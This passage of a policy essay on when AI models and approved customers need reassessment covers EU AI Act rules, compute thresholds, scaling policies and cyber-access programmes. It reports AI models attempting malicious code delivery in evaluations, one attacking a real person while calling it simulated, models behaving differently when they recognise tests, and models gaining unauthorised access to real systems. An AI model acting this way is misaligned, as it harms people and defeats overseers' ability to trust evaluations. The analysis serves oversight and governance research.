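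| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
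| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zero rates are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before the end of the test, and its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not confidently credit the improvement to better training, since the newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

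A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share q of them, then

true rate = observed rate / (1 − q).

For Mythos 5.1 to be as dangerous as Mythos 5 and still score 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests. That seems high, so better training probably explains at least part of the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, so an approval that depends on the 0.3% score needs stronger evidence.

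Later figures suggest that models are recognising tests more often. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5, but gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is reasonable, because an assessor can't work out from the percentage alone how far to adjust a test score.

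Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody was real. But models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model reasoned it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the test is fake. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing them as simulated.

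Deliberate cheating on tests is much older. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleaner during official tests. Measurements on the road eventually helped inspectors catch Volkswagen. The equivalent for AI is evidence from real use, which a developer mostly gets after release.

### Licences and resident evaluators

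Several proposals would let an authority refuse or withdraw permission for an AI system. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory outside tests of frontier models, with power to block or revoke a release.

Saparning's proposed certificate would license each deployment separately. An authority would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment (A), effects on outsiders (E), human control (C) and auditability (T), and approve it only if

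min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ,

where τ is the pass mark for that country and field. A higher R presumably has to mean less risk for this to work. Taking the minimum is sensible because it prevents excellent performance from making up for a missing off switch. In safety-critical settings, Saparning would also require the lower end of each score's confidence interval to reach the pass mark.

Saparning compares the certificate with those for aircraft. But unlike an aircraft wing, which bends the same way whether or not an inspector is present, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation between tests, but not for a difference between tests and real use. The power to revoke a licence is useful here, but only if the authority keeps receiving evidence after granting the licence.

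Resident evaluators could supply some of that evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei names METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, as a possible evaluator, and cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent.

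Anthropic committed to this step and had begun working with such evaluators by November, when Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would combine resident evaluators with risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and limits on how fast companies can use AI to build more powerful AI. One suggested limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

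There is some evidence that outside access helps. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about seven months before preparing to share them with METR led staff to find it.

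Resident evaluators are less useful for noticing changes among customers. Someone inside Anthropic would see a new training method long before release, but would probably not know that Tarn had taken on clients. A company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also presumably ask them to leave, which would limit their independence. This is a good reason for governments to make the arrangement compulsory at other companies, as Amodei has called for.

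#### Do such rules protect incumbents?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow down. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the September essay. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

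The objection is strongest against rules with high fixed costs. A company with billions in revenue can easily provide offices, staff and records for ten evaluators, but a start-up with 30 employees would struggle. A speed limit that slowed everyone equally could also preserve the current leader's advantage.

But Amodei's interests don't make the plan wrong, and Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make the risks worse. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the duties only to companies whose models pass a high capability threshold, which would mainly be firms like Anthropic. They could also have a public body choose the evaluators and set the pass marks. If Anthropic chose its own evaluators and helped write the rules for its competitors, Karpf's objection would be very hard to answer.

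### When one approval is enough

A single approval can be enough if access ends before much drift is likely, and if the model version, tools, users and purpose stay fixed until then. The provider should enforce these limits technically where it can, for example by cutting off access if someone adds a tool. The first check also has to be reliable. Checking a customer requires evidence the provider can verify, and checking a model requires tests so close to the real use that it would make little difference if the model recognised them.

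A provider can reasonably accept some undetected drift if the worst likely outcome is small and easy to reverse. If that outcome is catastrophic, even a few weeks of unmonitored access may be too risky. Publishing a model's weights can be too risky however good the check was, so the developer should be willing to conclude that it can't release them at all.

A university course could meet all of these conditions. Suppose 20 named students get two weeks of access to a fixed version of a model with ordinary safeguards, on a closed practice network with no internet connection, and their accounts then expire. The provider could check the university only once. If the university wanted the same access every term for three years, the provider should check it again each term.

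## Which changes to a model or system require a new assessment?

The university course can rely on one approval because the model, the tools and the students stay the same for two weeks. Most systems run for years, so whoever approves them has to decide in advance which changes will require a new assessment.

The letting agency from earlier, whose assistant gained access to tenants' files and then to email, could use any of five triggers for repeating its tests. It could repeat them every June (a calendar trigger), whenever someone adds a tool (a named event), when more than 1% of answers turn out to be wrong (a measured threshold), or after the assistant sends a tenant's file to a stranger (an incident). It could also promise to repeat them whenever it considers a change important (its own judgement). Laws and company policies use all five, often in combination, and many rules that appear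 to name an event or a threshold still leave the provider to judge whether the trigger has occurred.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters like accuracy, data and human oversight. The Act requires a new assessment "in the event of a substantial modification", even if the modified system stays with its current deployer (European Union, 2024).

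*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), says that a change requires a new assessment only if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. EU guidance on product rules lets the provider keep the tests and documents for anything the change does not affect.

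CERRE illustrates the definition with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the first assessment anticipated all of these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify.

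| Change | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies | The function and data are the same, but it affects more people |
| The HR department retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | This is routine, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The HR department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the settings menu | There is no new code or data, but different people reach the shortlist |
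| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy may change a lot, but the first assessment may have planned for it |

The answer matters to the retailer because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. If the HR department adds video analysis, the retailer could therefore take on a provider's duties. The Act also doesn't seem to require the retailer to tell the original vendor about the change, so the vendor may not know of it.

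Since only unforeseen changes require a new assessment, a vendor can avoid later assessments by listing many possible changes in the first one. This is reasonable if the vendor tests those changes. But if writing "we may replace the underlying model" makes every future replacement a foreseen change, the first approval will cover models that did not exist when it was given.

#### A new purpose without a new model

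A change of purpose can create new duties even if the software stays the same. Suppose a company uses a general-purpose chatbot, which is not a high-risk system, to build a tool that filters job applications. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. This is the right result because the chatbot's original tests probably didn't examine whether it ranks men and women fairly.

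The answer is less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its staff and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems. The chatbot also never needed a conformity assessment, so there is no earlier one to compare the new use with. Agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, make this harder still. An agent with access to a company's files might start sorting applicants as part of a larger task, even though no one decided to use it for hiring.

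#### Changes outside the system

The rule on substantial modification covers changes to the system, so it would not have reopened the approval of the Epic sepsis alert in April 2020, when the change was in the patients, not the software. For such cases the Act requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider of a high-risk system collects and analyses data on how it performs in use.

The EU has left providers a lot of freedom in how they monitor their systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A flexible plan can suit both a hospital and a bank, but it also allows a provider to measure the wrong thing. For example, a provider might track how well a medical model ranks patients and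 miss that its calibration has worsened.

#### Old systems that stay the same

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The same regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends this grace period, and the provider must then comply in full.

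This rule is simple, but it may discourage improvements. Suppose the vendor of an old hiring tool discovers in 2029 that a redesign would make it fairer to women. A significant redesign would require the vendor to pay for a full assessment, while leaving the tool alone would cost nothing extra. Some vendors will choose not to redesign, and the tool will go on ranking applicants who are less and less like those it was built for.

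### One third of the original training compute

The Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who fine-tunes such a model might also become a provider, but under European Commission guidelines this happens only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

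Very little fine-tuning comes close. Take a model with 70 billion weights and a customer who trains it on 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The customer's job is about 800,000 times smaller than that, and would need about 8 trillion tokens to reach it. Even if the original took only 10²³ operations, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, the job would be about 8,000 times smaller than the threshold.

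Yet 10 million tokens is enough for 20,000 fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each, over three times as many as the 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave. The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model's safeguards.

#### The case for a high threshold

An advantage of this high computation threshold is that a customer can work out before starting whether the duties will apply. Under a rule based on a "material change in behaviour", the customer would not know until the tests were done, and might then dispute the results.

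A low threshold would also burden very many small businesses. The Commission wants most people who adapt models to be free of the provider's obligations, and a dental practice that fine-tunes a model on its appointment messages would struggle to meet them. For those who cross the threshold, the Commission limits the duties to documenting the modification and the new training data, rather than the whole model.

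Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that numerical thresholds are easier to verify than criteria based on what a system does, but can cover too many cases or too few. Lowering this threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have to fall by a factor of 800,000 to include a job of 10 million tokens, and it would then include the dental practice as well.

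It makes more sense to keep the threshold for legal duties and rely on the fine-tuning service's automatic tests for safety. The dental practice can then remain an ordinary customer.

The Act's rule on purpose still applies. If the 10-million-token job turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, no matter how little computation the job used. But fine-tuning that removes a general chatbot's safeguards without giving it a high-risk purpose can fall outside both rules.

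The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so businesses can reasonably plan around the one-third figure.

### Changes approved in advance

The maker of a cleared device must normally apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model every three months might be applying constantly. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the agency has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the company can make frequent updates without a new application each time.

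The agency's guidance divides the plan into three parts. The maker first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will develop and test them, including the results they must achieve. Finally, it assesses their benefits and risks. Once the agency approves the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without seeking approval again.

For example, the maker of a tool that finds lung tumours on X-rays might get approval for a plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the tool still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The maker couldn't release an update under the plan if it found only 90%. Teaching the tool to detect tuberculosis would probably need a new application, because the plan covers only tumours.

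The main advantage is that the maker and the agency agree on which changes are acceptable before the maker has an update it is eager to sell. The EU Act has a similar exemption for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them.

A plan can cover only changes that someone anticipated, and it usually covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where several AI systems use each other's outputs. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System C, on the ward, uses that estimate to set its alarm, making it more sensitive for high-risk patients and less sensitive for low-risk patients to limit false alarms for staff.

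The maker of system A then releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A change plan covers the update, so it needs no new assessment. But if the update moves an elderly patient from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, system C will wait for worse readings before it alerts a nurse. System C hasn't changed, but it was tested with the old risk estimates. The hospital is the only party that can see both systems, so it should test them together after every update to either one. CERRE points out that the Act leaves it unclear who is responsible for this.

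### Triggers for the most powerful models

The EU AI Act places further duties, including risk assessments, on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

The code requires evaluations throughout a model's life, not just before release. According to Kwon and Casper, developers must set trigger points based on the computation used in training, the computation used to produce answers, and the tools and permissions available to the model. The second of these covers the effect AISI found when it raised agents' computing limit.

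The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks. It must update this report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", for instance because the model can now use additional tools. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as for a model that hasn't changed.

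#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, have nearly identical provisions on changes to models. Both require developers of the most powerful models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material changes to it within 30 days.

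Neither law defines "substantially modified". The developer must explain in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It could write a demanding test, such as one that covers any new tool that lets the model act on outside systems, or a vague one that almost never applies. Either way, the public can read and criticise the test.

Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also review their assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, another word that neither law defines. These requirements matter because internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would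 prohibit deployment that breaks its rules, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so the prohibition would not apply to a system used only inside the company.

New York law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and California law requires it within 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These requirements apply even if nobody predicted the cause of the incident, but only after something has gone wrong. Neither law appears to automatically require a new assessment of the model after an incident report. Adding that requirement would be useful, because an incident is often the first sign that an earlier assessment missed something.

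### From measured triggers to regular reports

Companies' own policies have moved away from measured triggers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. A model met this test if it had either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with gains from better methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate their effect.

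This rule accounted for the accumulation of small changes because it compared each model with the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. Suppose every new version increases effective compute by a factor of 1.5. The third version is 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times ahead of the assessed model, but the fourth is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times ahead and needs an assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version with the one just before it, no version would have reached a factor of four.

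Anthropic had changed the required interval between evaluations before. The first version of the policy required them every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial, and the explanation is plausible because testers with more time are more likely to find out what a model can do. But the longer interval also allows a model to change for twice as long between tests.

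Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, saying it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model it considers significantly riskier, in certain respects, than those in earlier reports.

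Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. The word "significantly" replaces the earlier fourfold threshold, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

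The reports can also be slow to show a change. Each one describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic changes something the day after that date, and the next report comes out six months after the first, the public may not learn of the change for about seven months.

#### What regular reports can find

Unlike a list of triggers, a regular report can reveal problems nobody thought to list. Anthropic's policy requires each report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the August 2026 report disclosed such a case. For 11 months, Anthropic had not applied its bioweapon classifiers, which detect requests for help with biological weapons, to 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded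 the verdict of its February report.

A trigger based on the model's capabilities would not have caught this, because the problem was a missing safeguard. The February report also missed it. The 11-month gap was public by mid-August, so it must have begun by mid-September 2025, more than four months before February. Regular review eventually helped, but it took at least two attempts.

The standard can change between reports too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that Anthropic had revised since the previous report. An unchanged model could therefore fall on the other side of a threshold. Anthropic records these revisions, so the old threshold can be applied to the new model to see whether the result differs.

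GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the risk reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. A report needs outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests it. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A fourfold threshold is of little use if it leads to careless tests, but outsiders could at least have noticed if Anthropic ignored the threshold.

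OpenAI has made a similar change. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version replaced that threshold with events such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. These events require new work if the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

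OpenAI's list is better suited to changes that don't alter the model itself. If Anthropic gave an old model powerful new tools, its rules on separate analyses might not apply, and the change might not be assessed until the next report. Anthropic's reporting schedule is more useful when nobody has noticed a change or everyone has dismissed it as minor. A good policy would include both a list and a schedule.

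### Small changes that add up

Under most of these rules, the provider decides whether a change is big enough to count. Kwon and Casper mainly criticize this because a company can call each small change immaterial even when the total is large. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then changes it every day in February with more fine-tuning, new tools and new ways of working. By March, the system may be able to do much more than in January, although no single change required the company to disclose anything.

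The quarterly summaries in California and New York limit how long this can go on, but the state receives only the company's summary, not the test results behind it. Kwon and Casper also point out that an internal system can split into several versions for different jobs, each of which then changes in its own way. A company that assessed one system in January might have six versions by March, all different from the one it assessed.

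The criticism doesn't require bad faith, because each addition can honestly look minor to the person making it, as at the letting agency.

#### Which version to compare with

When a test produces a score, the provider can compare each version with the approved one, as it could for the shop that retrains its assistant every month. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 90% of test questions when a provider approves it, and any fall of more than five points requires a new assessment. The provider then releases six updates, each lowering the score by four points. The second update would require a new assessment because the score would then be eight points below the approved version's, even though neither update lowered it by more than five points.

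| Version | Safe answers | Fall from the previous version | Fall from the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 86% | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 82% | 4 | **8** |
| Update 3 | 78% | 4 | **12** |
| Update 4 | 74% | 4 | **16** |
| Update 5 | 70% | 4 | **20** |
| Update 6 | 66% | 4 | **24** |

If the provider compares each update with the previous version, it never reaches the limit, and the model ends up 24 points worse. If it compares each update with the approved version, the second update requires a new assessment. More generally, when each update lowers the score by d points and the limit is L, the first update to require an assessment is the first one, n, for which

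n × d > L.

With a fall of one point per update, that would be the sixth.

Comparing each new version with the approved version also makes it easier to detect small changes that add up. If the test has 500 questions and the model gets about 90% right, chance alone typically moves the difference between two versions' scores by about two points, so the test couldn't reliably detect a one-point fall after a single update. Ten such updates would lower the score by ten points, but this would be clear only in a comparison with the approved version.

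Comparing each new version only with the approved one can miss a large drop, because a model can improve before it gets worse. If the score rises from 90% to 96% and then drops to 86%, it is only four points below the approved version, although users have seen it fall by ten points. The provider should therefore also look for large drops between versions.

A new approval can also reset the baseline. If reviewers accept the second update at 82%, the next limit is 77%, and another approval will lower it further. Each decision may seem reasonable, but together they can take the model well below what anyone would have approved at first. A fixed minimum, chosen before the first release, would prevent this. If the provider sets it at 80%, the third update fails no matter what the reviewers decided about the second.

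#### Changes without a score

Tools, permissions and new groups of users don't have scores, so they are harder to add up. One crude option is to reopen the approval after, say, every fifth change that the provider has called minor. This would sometimes create unnecessary work, because five new spelling dictionaries are less of a concern than one tool that can send money.

CERRE suggests a more flexible approach that would leave routine updates outside the rule. It warns that if "substantial modification" is read too broadly, providers may stop improving their systems for fear of another assessment. As a safeguard, regulators could require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though CERRE cautions that this would increase compliance costs.

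Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or commented on its series of papers, and all three would benefit from a narrow rule. CERRE says its research is independent. In any case, the backstop would largely answer Kwon and Casper, because the provider could still call each update minor but would have to defend the total change.

The backstop needs a record of what has changed. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies could keep auditable logs of modifications, evaluations and incidents for regulators to inspect. If a log shows 60 changes in three months, all marked as immaterial, an inspector can run the original tests on the current version instead of arguing about each change. The inspector can also add tests for any new tools and compare the results with those the company submitted for approval.

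## What must approved customers keep doing, and what happens if they stop?

Laws and company policies determine when a provider must reassess a model, but a customer's duties after approval come mostly from its contract with the provider. Many of these duties are public for the two programmes that loosen safeguards for vetted security teams, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak.

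### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced the current three tiers in October. The lowest, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organisations. The middle tier, Red Team Access, covers penetration testing and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security hole. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing critical systems such as those that control aircraft or move money between banks. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage.

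Anthropic's software enforces several of the conditions. If a customer with Red Team Access goes over its limit of 75 users on Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, all of its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it is back under the limit. Administrators count towards the limit, so a customer can exceed it by accident. The platform also keeps a workspace inactive until its access keys meet the rules. The two higher tiers already require customers to disable access keys and have their software sign in another way, and Defense Access will do the same in December.

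For other conditions, Anthropic relies on the customer's word. An applicant for Red Team Access attests that it runs background checks, restricts outgoing network traffic and has its testers work on devices it controls. Anthropic's public rules don't mention any later inspection.

Whether Anthropic approves a service for clients depends partly on how much access the clients have to the model. In a "managed service", the customer's staff operate Claude and give the client only finished work, such as a report. The application must name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but it does not yet accept products that let users write their own prompts.

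Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, whereas someone who receives only a software patch has little opportunity to do so. This reasoning makes sense for patches but is less convincing for penetration testing, where the finished report lists ways into somebody's system. The provider or the testing firm still has to make sure the client owns that system.

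#### Does an approval expire?

Anthropic's help page gives no renewal date, and neither does *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic approval email that a customer posted online. The email dates from September, before the new tiers. It limits the approval to the uses described in the application, and Anthropic reserves the right to revoke or narrow the approval if the customer goes beyond them.

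The programme's own terms might contain an expiry date, but outsiders can't check. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, applicants see any additional programme terms when they are asked to accept them, and Anthropic doesn't appear to publish them elsewhere.

According to an early October version of Anthropic's help page, existing members did not have to apply again, which suggests that approvals can last a long time. Members kept their old access on their old terms, and Anthropic promised to move them to a suitable tier for three newer models, including Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have reviewed them itself when it chose their tiers, but a firm that described its work in April, when the programme covered weaker models, could receive a much stronger one without describing that work again.

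### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak has two main tiers. Blue is for defensive work and is open to individuals, while Red is for organisations that carry out advanced security testing. The contract appears in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of the application form from before the name change.

Customers must report material changes, but the contract also makes it a material breach not to tell OpenAI in writing when "any information" on the form has changed. Read literally, the clause covers even a new phone number. OpenAI is unlikely to remove a customer over a phone number, but the wording gives it a lot of discretion.

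Only the customer's own personnel may use the access, and the customer may not share or sell it to third parties without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI can demand more documents or assurances at any time as a condition of continued access. The customer must also cover claims by third parties that arise from use outside the contract, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply.

OpenAI's newer Daybreak pages repeat the ban on outside use but leave the duty to report changes to the contract, where it presumably remains.

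Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not automatically extend an approval to its strongest models. It keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for customers with only Blue approval, and even Red customers need a separate approval for the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber. In effect, moving to a more capable model can require a new approval. This is sensible because a customer that OpenAI trusted with a weaker model may not have good enough security for a stronger one.

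| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Not under Daybreak; a separate partner programme exists |
| Changes to the application | No duty in the programme's public rules | Written notice |
| Stronger models | Included in every tier | Some need Red or a separate approval |
| Access keys | Expire within seven days, or banned | Allowed from approved projects |
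| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | Arranged separately |
| New documents | No specific power in the public rules | OpenAI can demand them at any time |
| Renewal date | None published | None published |

Anthropic's consumer terms are the one exception to the entry on changes, because they require individuals to give correct and current account information. This requirement covers a name or an email address, but probably not a new line of work.

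### Tarn Security under both programmes

Suppose Tarn has Red Team Access from Anthropic and Daybreak Red from OpenAI, and told both companies it would test only its own systems.

| What Tarn does | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tester to the same team | Nothing, up to the limit | Probably needs OpenAI to approve the user |
| Starts using a stronger model | Nothing | Nothing for GPT-6.2 Astra; new approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
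| Starts testing clients' systems | New application for the service | Written notice, and entry to the partner programme |
| Moves the work to another company account | New application | Correction request to OpenAI |
| Gets a new owner | Nothing in the public rules | Written notice if the form is no longer accurate |
| Discovers stolen access | Nothing in the programme's public rules | Immediate notice |

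Both companies treat client work as a serious change, but Tarn could misread OpenAI's rules. One OpenAI page allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, which a penetration tester normally has from its client. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services". A manager who had read only the first page might start client work believing it was allowed.

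The biggest gap in Anthropic's public rules concerns the sale. One reason the early October help page gives for refusing applicants is the risk that someone could compel a customer to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. If Tarn's buyer worked mainly for an intelligence agency, Tarn might no longer qualify, even though the same testers were doing the same work. Anthropic may cover this in the terms that only applicants see. If it doesn't, a short clause requiring notice of a new owner would be an easy improvement.

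The new key rules would help more with the theft, because a customer with Red Team Access no longer has working API keys to steal. The thief would need another way in, perhaps by taking over an employee's computer. Anthropic can enforce these rules without waiting for Tarn to notice or report anything.

Software can count users and check keys, but it can't easily detect a change in Tarn's ownership or in a tester's reason for probing a server. To learn of those changes, the provider depends much more on what Tarn chooses to report.

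### Why would a customer report itself?

A customer that reports a change may have to stop profitable work while the provider reviews it. If it says nothing, it may lose its access later, but only if the provider finds out. Considering money alone, Tarn should report the change if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the provider would otherwise find out, L is what Tarn would then lose, and c is the cost of reporting.

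Suppose, using invented figures, that a week's delay would cost Tarn $5,000 and removal from the programme would cost $200,000. Reporting is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 2.5%. But if the provider would refuse the new work and Tarn would lose $150,000 in contracts, the chance would have to be above 75%. This is why a quick and predictable review matters. Anthropic aims to decide on a managed service in about a week, which keeps the cost of delay low for firms that are likely to get approval. Applications for Red Team Access have a target of two weeks but were taking longer because of high demand.

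OpenAI's liability clause increases L. That should matter to a large company with a legal department, but much less to a firm with three employees and too little money to pay a huge claim.

The provider can also increase p by using its power to demand documents from customers it does not suspect. If OpenAI asked a random 5% of customers each year to prove that their forms were still accurate, and those checks reliably exposed unreported changes, Tarn's chance of discovery would be at least 5% a year. That would be enough in the first example but far too little in the second. OpenAI has not published how often it demands documents this way.

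Tarn also has to realise that it has something to report. The employee who filled in the form may have left, and the salesperson who signs the first client may never have seen it. Anthropic doesn't let customers edit a submitted application, and its help page describes no way to update one other than applying for a new service or tier. But customers can download a copy, so a new manager can compare it with the firm's current work.

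A provider could reduce honest mistakes by regularly sending customers their original description and asking whether it is still accurate. This would also make dishonesty harder. Tarn can currently hide a change by doing nothing, but if asked, it would have to lie in writing, which some people who would stay silent won't do.

The known cases give little reason to rely on self-reporting. Journalists and researchers exposed Unit 8200's archive and the immigration searches on Flock's cameras. Those customers may not have had a reporting duty like OpenAI's, so the cases don't show how well one works. A duty to report is still worth having because honest customers then know what to do, and the provider has clear grounds to act against customers who don't report. But the provider also needs a way to notice unreported changes.

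### Narrowing, suspension and removal

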